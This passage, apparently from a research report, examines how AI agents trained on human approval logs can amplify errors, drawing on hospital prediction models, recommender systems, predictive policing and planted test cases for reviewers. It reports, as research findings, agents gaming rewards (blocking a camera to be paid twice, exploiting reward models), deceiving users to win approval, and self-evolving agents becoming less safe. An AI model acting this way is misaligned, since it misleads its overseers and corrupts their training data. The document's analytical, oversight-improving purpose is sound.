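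An approval log meets some of these conditions. Reviewers give their verdicts before the action runs, so the verdicts do not depend on its outcome. However, a reviewer who clicks quickly probably hasn't thought much about what the action will lead to. And if a developer adds up approvals over a whole task, the agent again has an incentive to act in ways that make later approvals more likely.

MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time. Replacing the human overseer with a trained model may reduce performance further. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses a grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect its reward twice. Ordinary training produced this behaviour in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval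 never did. With the best learned overseer, the agent never did this either, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and longer training might close some of the gap.

*RLHS* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite, which is to simulate the consequences, show them to the person, and then ask for a rating. It argues that the AI's output can distort a person's forecast, and gives a theoretical case that hindsight generally reduces the problem. A user who had already learned that there were no *Hamilton* tickets would not have rewarded the false report. Farquhar and colleagues reply that rewarding outcomes restores the incentive for multi-step schemes, and that other methods should deal with deception within a single step.

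Whether it is safer to judge an agent's actions by their outcomes or by a reviewer's advance approval probably depends on whether the agent can tamper with the evidence. A card company's records can show whether a shop paid a refund twice, and the agent can't edit them, so waiting for that outcome gives a better label than a reviewer's forecast. The case for approving each step in advance is stronger when an agent works for hours and writes the files people will later use to judge it.

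## Do labelling errors grow when the agent is retrained repeatedly?

A developer who retrains an agent every month trains each version on a log that the previous version helped to produce, so mistakes can carry over. If the refund agent proposes a double payment and a reviewer approves it, the next version becomes more likely to propose double payments, and reviewers may approve those too. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this process error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. A model's errors corrupt later labels, and each update reinforces them until the model predicts its own outputs instead of the truth.

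Their label rule covers a model that answers 1 or 0. If the right answer is 1, the recorded label is always 1. If the right answer is 0 and the model also answers 0, the label is 0. If the right answer is 0 but the model answers 1, the label becomes 1 with probability p:

P(label = 1 | right answer = 0, model's answer = 1) = p

In a refund log, 1 would mean "pay" and p would be the share of wrong payments that reviewers approve. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, which corresponds to a p of 0.864. Adam and colleagues set p to 1 in almost all their experiments, which assumes that reviewers never catch a mistake, so their results describe a worst case.

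The rule comes from intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the doctors switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record of the death is accurate, but the patient might have lived with treatment. The next model, trained on that record, learns to predict death for similar patients.

### A simulation with hospital records

The researchers tested the rule on MIMIC-IV, which has records of about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then updated each model every year until 2019 and tested it on the following year's patients. The patients were real, but no doctor had acted on these predictions, and the researchers simulated the feedback by changing the labels themselves.

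A model like this gives each patient a risk score, and a threshold turns the score into a prediction. The usual choice is the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of predicted deaths that are correct against the share of actual deaths that the model predicts. That threshold gave a false-positive rate (the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die) of 19%. A more cautious threshold lowered the rate to 9%. Its F1 score was lower at first, but from about 2002 the models using it were better on average at distinguishing patients who survived from those who died.

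The size of the gap makes sense because deaths were rare. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by the same group, puts the death rate in these records at about 10%. With 90% survivors, a false-positive rate of 0.19 turns 17% of all new labels into false deaths, which outnumber the real ones. A rate of 0.09 turns about 8% of labels into false deaths. An agent's log has the same problem if most proposed actions are bad, but most are probably good, so wrong approvals would make up a much smaller share of the labels.

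Correcting mistakes at random worked better than avoiding them with a stricter threshold. One model had a false-positive rate of 0.2, and the simulation corrected half of its false positives at random. Another had a stricter threshold, a false-positive rate of 0.1 and no corrections. Both added about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes only the mistakes the model was least sure of, while random correction also removes half of the confident ones.

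This is a reason for a refund shop to check some proposals at random as well as the doubtful ones. But the errors reviewers ordinarily catch aren't a random sample. For hidden double payments that they always miss, p is 1 and the worst case applies.

At a false-positive rate of 0.2, performance declined far less for a logistic regression than for a network with four hidden layers, which was flexible enough to learn the wrong labels in detail. Without feedback, the network performed better than the regression once it had enough data. Language models are much more flexible than either, but results from such small networks may not carry over to them.

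### Why performance can look stable

A developer who tests a new version against the log is using labels that contain the old version's mistakes. In their 2020 study, Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update so that the false-positive rate, measured on the training and update data, returned to its target. The refund shop could do the same and allow each version to pay 20% of the requests that the log marks as not owed. If reviewers approve everything, 100 requests that really aren't owed would fare like this:

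| Version | Marked "not owed" in the data | Wrongly paid | Measured false-positive rate | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 + 16 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 64 | 36 + 12.8 | 20% | 48.8% |

The second version pays the 20 kinds of request that the log now marks as owed, plus 20% of the other 80. The measured rate never changes. The example is harsher than the experiment, because it assumes the developer has no clean data left from before the agent's launch.

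Some common measures, such as AUC, can hide the decline even when the test labels are correct. AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same if feedback raises every patient's score without changing their order, even though more survivors end up above the alarm threshold. Roughly this happened when the researchers updated a logistic regression 50 times. On test data with correct labels, its AUC stayed stable while its false-positive rate kept rising.

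They also found that, with clean labels, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did much better if they updated it every year than if they left it as it was in 1997. With feedback, the model they never updated did better. Retraining on a contaminated log can therefore be worse than keeping an outdated model.

The study also simulated doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgment. This slowed the rise in false positives considerably, even when the doctors' false-positive rate was as high as the model's. The rise was similar when the doctors' rate was lower. The doctors presumably helped because they made different mistakes from the model, whereas reviewers who simply accept a proposal repeat any mistakes in it.

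### Evidence from a hospital's warning system

CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has warned staff since October 2020 about patients on medical wards who are likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed up 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration. They then modelled what retraining on the affected records would do. Each retraining changed AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. A model that started at 0.80 and lost 0.01 each time would fall to 0.75 after five retrainings.

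This is much milder than the Boston simulation, and it draws on what clinicians did after an alert. But the retraining was still calculated, using a range of assumed rates. The case closest to CHARTwatch's observed performance assumed that an alert saved the patient 10% of the time.

The mechanism is also different, because in Toronto the model's correct alerts lead to wrong labels. An alert leads to treatment, the patient recovers, and the record shows a patient with worrying signs who did not deteriorate. A model retrained on that record learns that such signs are harmless. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success and contrast it with a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their example of the latter, a model gives a certain kind of patient a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital denies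 a form of life support to anyone below 10%. These patients then die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%.

A rubber-stamped approval resembles the self-fulfilling case because it confirms the agent's mistake, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of the effect of careless approvals. It is also not typical of all warning systems. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* describes a simulation in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly cleared) after a single retraining, while its sensitivity stayed at 90%.

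Successful warnings can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study a risk score that prompts people to intervene, followed by a new score fitted to the results. A higher prediction brings more intervention and so a lower risk next time:

next prediction = h(current prediction), where h falls as the prediction rises

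In a simple example, 40% of a certain kind of refund would be fraudulent if nobody investigated. The first model predicts 40%, so staff investigate, and only 20% of the refunds they pay turn out to be fraudulent. The next model predicts 20%, so staff investigate less, and the rate rises to 30%. Later models predict 30%, then 25%, and the predictions settle near 27%. If staff reacted twice as strongly, the predictions would alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that this kind of oscillation occurs when the slope of h at its balance point is −1 or steeper.

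Their result assumes that every new model fits its data perfectly, so better modelling would not fix the problem. Predictions may also stop changing without being good, because the point where they settle generally doesn't minimise bad outcomes. One remedy they discuss is to keep a random group of cases for which nobody calculates the score, although those cases lose any benefit the score brings.

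### When errors grow, settle or fade

None of these results gives the amount of independent labelling that would keep errors under control. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit for one version of the problem. In each round, the developer adds m new labels from people working independently and k labels made by the current model, then retrains on all the data so far. Let δ be the initial calibration error, the most by which a newly trained model's average output can differ from the labels it learned from. If 60% of the labels are "pay" and the model pays 61% of the time, the difference is one percentage point. The model's bias then stays within

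(m + k)/m × δ

however many rounds there are. With 100 independent labels and 900 model-made ones per round, the factor is 10, so an initial error of one point can grow to at most 10 points. With equal numbers of each, the factor is 2. With no independent labels, the formula gives no limit.

A simplified version shows where the factor comes from. If λ is the share of labels that copy the model, then

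next error = λ × current error + δ

The error stops changing when it equals δ/(1 − λ), which is the same as (m + k)/m × δ. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses the case in which each model reproduces its training data exactly, so δ is zero. The old error then shrinks by the factor λ every round. The table applies the equation to an agent that starts with an error of five points, and assumes that new errors always point in the same direction:

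| Labels that copy the agent | New error per round | Error after 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point | 25 points | Keeps growing |
| 90% | 1 point | 9.4 points | Settles at 10 |
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points | Settles at 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 points | Stays at 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.6 points | Fades away |

Labelling errors grow without limit only if almost every label copies the agent's decision and each retrained version adds new mistakes. With a steady supply of correct, independent labels, errors level off, and they shrink if training also adds little new error.

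Keeping old data can help or hurt, depending on what is in it. In Hardt's model, the first dataset is wrong, and keeping everything slows recovery. With 10% independent labels, halving the remaining error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. By contrast, Adam and colleagues found in 2022 that frequent updates did more damage when old data was discarded but made no significant difference when it was kept, because their oldest data came from before the model could influence anything. A developer has good reason to keep verdicts from before the agent's launch and less reason to keep those from its careless early months.

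Taori and Hashimoto do not discuss approval logs. Applying their limit to one means counting each rubber-stamped approval as a label the model made, since the reviewer added nothing to the agent's own proposal. That is an interpretation of the theorem, and most of its conditions fit an approval log badly:

| The theorem assumes | In an approval log |
|---|---|
| The m labels come from people whom the model does not influence | Reviewers see the agent's proposal first |
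| Both kinds of label cover random samples of the same cases | Rules, users or the agent choose which cases people review |
| The mix of cases stays the same | Customers, products and the agent's tasks change |
| δ holds for any set of labels and does not grow as data accumulates | Nobody has measured this for agents |

The proof also assumes that each round's dataset is a fresh sample, which should matter little when there is plenty of data. The limit applies to an average, so an agent could approve the right share of refunds overall while paying the wrong customers.

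Even careful reviewers may not count fully towards m. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in quotations from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. They were no faster than the others and failed simple checks of understanding no more often, so they don't seem to have been careless. Grading the language model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance. The adopted suggestions were not independent judgements, though they weren't necessarily wrong, since the themes were open to interpretation.

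Independent labels can still be wrong. If every reviewer believes that a scuffed box counts as "unused", more of their verdicts will only bring the agent closer to that belief. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) examines how well people decide with help from a model of a given quality. Retraining on their decisions should improve the model if they do better than it does alone, and degrade it if they do worse. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked GPT-4's answers were slightly less accurate than the answers themselves, so a model that learned to match them would have gained nothing.

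### What has happened with language models

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments show how much depends on δ. They trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures were dogs, and after many rounds the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 points, even though the model made 80% of the new labels. In another test, models labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. Women made up about 70% of the correct labels for the chosen activities, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. Multiplying this initial error of 20 points by a factor of 5 gives a limit of 100 points, which is too high to constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time.

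The third test used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences, and the model again produced 80% of the new examples. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked its words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theorem's limit. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the search method, which is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

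Suppose 60% of a certain kind of refund should be paid, but the agent can't tell which. If it pays each one with 60% probability, the share paid stays at about 60%, whereas always choosing the likelier answer raises it to 100%. Training for approval pushes an agent towards always choosing the likelier answer, so its δ may be large.

Repeated training can also reduce errors when the labels are independent of the model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model against a reward model for four rounds, collecting new labels on its latest answers each time. In the first round, the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. This exploitation decreased over later rounds as the reward model improved, most when the researchers kept the labels from every round, but it never disappeared. A larger fixed model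 provided the labels instead of people, so they could not drift or follow the language model's suggestions, as reviewers' verdicts can.

Agents that learn from their own past work have become less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that stored experiences and reused them in later tasks. The success rate of attacks on them rose sharply, then levelled off above its starting point, and safety declined further in longer runs. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks, up from 39.5%. No person can veto a change in the loops this survey covers. These results show that an agent's own output can be harmful to learn from, but not whether human approvals would slow the decline or speed it up.

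*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that people would speed up the growth of errors, because they adopt a model's biases and their decisions carry those biases into the next model's data. It cites hiring experiments in which participants copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly. These experiments support the claim that people adopt a model's biases, but the paper does not measure how bias changes from one generation of models to the next.

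No published study appears to have retrained a language-model agent over several rounds using real people's verdicts on its proposals, and independently checked its errors after each round. Williams and colleagues came close, but they used simulated users whose ratings they designed. Cursor runs a similar loop with real users, but most of its published results are measures close to the reward, not independent checks.

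## What do recommender systems show about learning from one's own choices?

A recommender system picks a few films, songs or products from a large catalogue to show each user and records which ones the user clicks. Its developers then retrain it on those clicks. Nobody has properly tested this kind of loop on agents, but an approval log comes about in much the same way, with proposed actions in place of items and verdicts in place of clicks. In both cases the data cover only what the system put forward.

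### Three biases in click data

Exposure bias occurs when a model's earlier recommendations affect what users do and therefore what the log contains. An item that nobody saw has no clicks, even if some users would want it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a less obvious form, in which an item gets fewer clicks because it usually appears beside a more popular one. If the refund agent never proposes store credit for late returns, its log can't show whether reviewers would approve that.

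Position bias is people's tendency to click items near the top of a list more often, regardless of relevance. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate the effect by multiplying an item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list. The tenth item must then be more than six times as appealing as the first to win the click. A reviewer choosing among several proposed refunds may favour the top one in the same way.

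*Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) defines popularity bias as a system's tendency to keep showing popular items and to show relevant but less popular ones too rarely. An agent that learns by imitation can develop the same bias. Suppose it proposes 1,000 full refunds and 100 store credits for similar returns, and reviewers approve 90% of each. The log then contains 900 approved refunds and 90 approved credits, so an agent trained to imitate approved actions would learn to propose refunds ten times as often as credits. A model trained to predict the reviewers' verdict would give both a 90% chance of approval.

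### Simulations of repeated retraining

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared several common recommenders with an ideal one that knew how much each user would benefit from each item. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. When the researchers retrained them after each of 90 rounds, users became steadily more alike without benefiting more from what they consumed.

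The users' tastes had not changed, so the extra similarity came from the recommendations. Users who benefited least had generally become most like their nearest neighbour, but this correlation doesn't show which caused the other. Chaney and colleagues also warn that tests on logged clicks favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the log.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, simulated which of the recommended films people would pick, and added those picks to the data. With all three algorithms they tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone shrank. Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes shifted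 more than men's, moving closer to those of the mostly male population as a whole.

The paper describes the rise in popularity with a short formula:

next average popularity = current average + K × θ / (D + K)

Here D is the number of ratings already in the data, K is the number of new picks, and θ is how much more popular the recommended films are than those already in the data. With 900 old ratings, 100 new picks and a θ of 50, the new picks make up a tenth of the data, so the average popularity rises by a tenth of θ, which is 5.

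The formula assumes that recommended films are always more popular than those in the data, so it builds in a rise in popularity. The simulated users also chose a film by its place in the list, regardless of whether it suited them. They therefore represent film viewers poorly, but are fairly good models of reviewers who rubber-stamp whatever the agent puts first.

A more realistic simulation produced weaker and less uniform effects. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 Last.fm users. They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied how often users followed the recommendations.

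On the Amazon data, purchases became concentrated on fewer items, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for all sales. With the recommender that had the largest effect, the coefficient was 0.71 if nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 if everybody did. On the Last.fm data, the recommendations made little difference to concentration. On both datasets, concentration rose more slowly in later rounds and seemed to be levelling off.

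Each user's own choices also became less varied over time, but the decline was similar however often users followed the recommendations, so the recommenders were probably not the main cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, they favoured popular items and things they had bought before, which can narrow their choices without any recommender.

### When exposure changes what people want

Recommendations might also change people's tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse a user whose interest in an item, μ, rises by δ after a click and falls by δ if the user sees the item and doesn't click. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so the average change each time the item appears is:

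δ × (2/(1 + e^(−μ)) − 1)

If δ is positive, this change has the same sign as μ, so a slight liking or dislike tends to grow stronger. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when they drift without limit from where they began, and prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if an item keeps appearing.

In one simulation of a recommender system, the user saw five of 100 items at a time. The display and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items, except when the system chose items at random. This happened faster with a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly than with two recommenders that had to learn them from clicks.

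Choosing items at random slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Adding a little randomness to the all-knowing recommender sped the drift up, because the recommender then came across items whose appeal grew faster. Only a steady supply of new items stopped the drift, and only in systems that tried enough of them.

A refund agent could similarly affect reviewers who get used to its habits, such as refunding shipping fees. An agent that predicts approval more accurately would propose such refunds more often, so better prediction would not protect the shop's standards.

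Real people's views may not shift this easily. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, using an interface that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result doesn't rule out slower changes over months. Political attitudes are also probably harder to change than a reviewer's opinion about shipping fees.

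### A field experiment on a video platform

A large field experiment suggests that a recommender can fail to learn what users want because it rarely shows them that content. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Celebrities recorded videos telling people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform ranked these videos slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m., until one appeared in the user's feed.

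The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The campaign was supposed to reduce late-night use, but late-night use in the first group as a whole rose by 14.75% during the campaign. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, it was still 3.6% higher than in the second group. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the platform had changed very little of what anyone saw.

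Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. These users had few chances to react to it, so ordinary feedback was "self-censoring" and did not correct the problem. The reminders produced new reactions, and the recommender learned from them. In support of this account, people's feeds shifted towards games and anime and away from books and cars, and stayed that way after the campaign. However, in the following weeks the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% of its earlier level, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that these users liked celebrity content.

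A brief change in what people saw had effects that outlasted it, whatever the exact mechanism. If a refund shop tried a new kind of proposal for a week and then trained its agent on the responses, the agent's behavior might change for much longer than that. This could be useful if the agent had been overlooking a good option, but if the reviewers were careless that week, the effects could be just as hard to undo.

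### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour, but crime in the area they didn't visit goes unrecorded.

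Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each area, and every patrol finds a crime wherever it goes. If the first three draws all happen to favour area A, the urn changes like this:

| Patrol | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The chance that the first three patrols all go to A is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or 25%, which is twice the chance of three heads in a row. If they do, A has an 80% chance of getting the next patrol, even though both areas have the same amount of crime. Before the first patrol, A's long-run share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. More patrols don't correct the early luck, because each area's new records are on average in proportion to the patrols it already gets.

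Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates in two areas differ even slightly, one area eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of patrols in proportion to crime, but its share in the urn model tends towards 100%.

This can take a very long time. Ignoring luck, B's count grows roughly in proportion to A's count to the power 1.1. If A and B start with ten balls each, the police would have to record about 1,400 crimes before B got 60% of the patrols, and hundreds of billions before it got 90%. When the rates are this close, early luck and old records matter much more in practice than the eventual runaway.

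The runaway was faster in a simulation based on Oakland, California, where the gap between areas was wider. The researchers took the two areas with the most recorded incidents and estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day in one and 2.82 in the other. The first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

Their correction is to discard some of the records from heavily patrolled areas. After discovering a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new one only if the two draws have different colours. If A gets 90% of the patrols, this drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B:

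| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered, at a rate of 10% | 90 | 10 |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The two areas now look the same, as they should, but 82 of the 100 records are lost. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, this kind of filtering brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. Inverse-probability weighting also corrects the imbalance, by giving each record from A less weight, and it doesn't discard any records.

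Crimes reported by residents also help, because they don't depend on where the police go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, much closer to 56.7% than to 100%. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

A refund shop would create the same loop if it assigned reviewers to product categories based on how many wrong refunds they had found there. The shop can fix this more easily than the police in this model can, because its log also records the reviews that found nothing wrong. It should compare error rates instead of counts, since six mistakes in 60 reviews and four in 40 are both a rate of 10%.

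### Random exposure and weighting

Recommender researchers have had success in correcting for uneven exposure. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) first shows how misleading an uncorrected log can be. The researchers filled in the gaps in a set of film ratings to make a complete table, then revealed only 5% of it. They revealed mostly high ratings because people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like.

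"Recommendations as Treatments" compared two imaginary models that wrongly gave five stars to some films. The first model's mistakes were on films worth one star, and the second's were on films worth four. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but when measured only on the ratings in the log, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173. The worse model looked much better because its mistakes were on bad films, whose ratings the log seldom contained. Inverse-probability weighting recovered the true figures.

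Weighting also improved training on real data. The researchers trained models on more than 300,000 ratings from a Yahoo music service, all for songs that users chose themselves, then tested them on songs that the service picked at random for 5,400 users to rate. The weighted model had a mean squared error of 0.989, compared with 1.891 for the same kind of model without weights. On a smaller set of ratings from people shopping for coats, weighting reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093.

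The researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the weights for Yahoo. The unweighted model didn't have this information, which may partly explain why it did worse. Still, these ratings helped correct a log more than a hundred times as large, and the rest provided the fair test needed to tell which model was better.

There is less evidence on whether weighting also works over many rounds of retraining. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made users less alike and increased their benefit. They advise developers to at least record what the system recommended alongside what users did, since nobody can calculate the weights later without a record of the recommendations.

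### How far the comparison goes

The recommender studies are a good guide to one problem with approval logs, which is that the system's own choices determine what data it gets. The problem is the same whether the system suggests songs or refunds. In one respect it is easier to solve for an agent, because a shop can have someone review a randomly chosen refund before paying it, whereas a recommender has to show people an unpromising song to find out whether they like it. It is harder to learn about actions the agent never proposes, because proposing them at random would waste reviewers' time and could do harm if anyone approved them.

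The comparison is weaker because clicks and approvals mean different things. A click is reasonable evidence of what a user wanted at that moment, whereas an approval is a judgment that an action is correct, and that judgment can be wrong. If reviewers approve every hidden double payment, weighting the log will accurately estimate how often they approve double payments, but it won't reveal that those approvals were mistakes. However, some approvals can be checked against outside evidence. A shop can compare a refund with the card company's records, while no outside record can settle whether someone really likes a song.

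Some effects that these studies count as harms would not be harmful in an agent's decisions. Chaney and colleagues count it as a harm when users with different tastes end up consuming the same things. But a refund agent is supposed to treat similar customers alike, so more uniform decisions are a problem only if the agent starts to ignore real differences between cases.

Recommender studies also mostly measure averages, such as how much users benefit or how far predicted ratings are from real ones. Averages work well for films, where a bad suggestion wastes an evening at most. Suppose one agent makes 100 mistakes that cost $20 each, and another makes 20 such mistakes but also deletes a customer database, which costs $50,000. The second agent makes far fewer mistakes and would probably have the higher approval rate, but it does about 25 times as much damage. A random sample large enough to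 estimate the average error rate would probably miss the deletion.

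## How can the logs be checked and corrected before training?

The refund shop can't tell from its log alone whether reviewer A's approvals are any good. It also needs cases whose right answer it already knows, people who judge the same cases independently, or later events that show who was right. All of these cost money, so the log loses some of its appeal as a nearly free source of data.

### Planted test cases

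Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fake threats. Software called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the object, the software reveals that it was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added fake items to about 3% of bags. Screeners who caught more of the fake items also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. However, screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fake ones. Scores on planted cases are therefore better for identifying careful reviewers than for estimating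 how many bad actions they catch.

Scoring one person reliably takes many planted cases. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences in skill, and 0.7 is a common minimum for comparing groups. Screeners needed 93 tests to reach 0.7 in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because by then most of them were catching over 90% of the fake items, which made them hard to tell apart. A reliability of 0.9, which is better for decisions about individuals, took between 357 and 728 tests. If 3% of a refund reviewer's cases were planted and the reviewer handled 20 cases a day, 100 tests would take about eight months. The shop could estimate the average for all its reviewers much sooner.

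A developer can test an agent's reviewers by planting mistakes that do no harm if approved. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, for example, the screen displayed a dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing dangerous. The developer must then remove the planted cases from the training data. The cases should also resemble mistakes the agent really makes. Reviewers who easily catch a wrong price may miss a double payment, so a test made up of wrong prices would overstate how well they catch the agent's mistakes.

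Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. In about one in six images, the fake item lay at an unnatural angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. The overall effect was small. Without these images, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The software produced unrealistic images much more often when it placed an item among loose objects in a tray than when it placed one in a bag. A planted refund should therefore go into a realistic customer history.

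Screeners can also recognize a test when its images are repeated. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether scores rose because screeners became more skilled or because they had seen the images before. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. They also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software confirms that it didn't add a test image, which is one reason to keep running covert tests.

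### How feedback changes reviewers' errors

Planted cases with feedback also train the reviewers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They had to spot blasts, which are cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers and came with immediate feedback. The researchers set the share of blasts among these feedback images at 20% for some workers and 50% for others. Among the remaining images, the share was 20% for everyone.

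Workers whose feedback contained 20% blasts missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. Workers whose feedback contained 50% blasts labeled the same images but missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. Models trained on the labels showed much the same pattern. When the feedback contained 20% blasts and workers gave yes-or-no answers, the combined labels of nine workers missed 28% of blasts, and the models trained on them missed 24%.

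Epping and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep two separate streams of known cases. The monitoring stream should contain bad cases as often as real work does, so that it measures reviewers under normal conditions. The training stream gives reviewers feedback and can contain more bad cases, especially if misses have serious consequences. Airport software, by contrast, uses the same fake items for both purposes. But a realistic monitoring stream is hard to build when bad actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, the stream needs 100,000 cases to include 100 bad ones, so most companies would have to use a higher share of bad cases and assume the results overstate how well reviewers perform.

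Half of the workers gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which allowed the researchers to correct the labels afterwards with this formula:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and the images with known answers determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, a probability of 35% becomes 59%, so the label changes from "healthy" to "blast". For workers who had seen 20% blasts in their feedback, correcting only their individual answers raised the miss rate to 58%. Correcting the nine-worker averages as well lowered it to about 9%, with false alarms near 3%.

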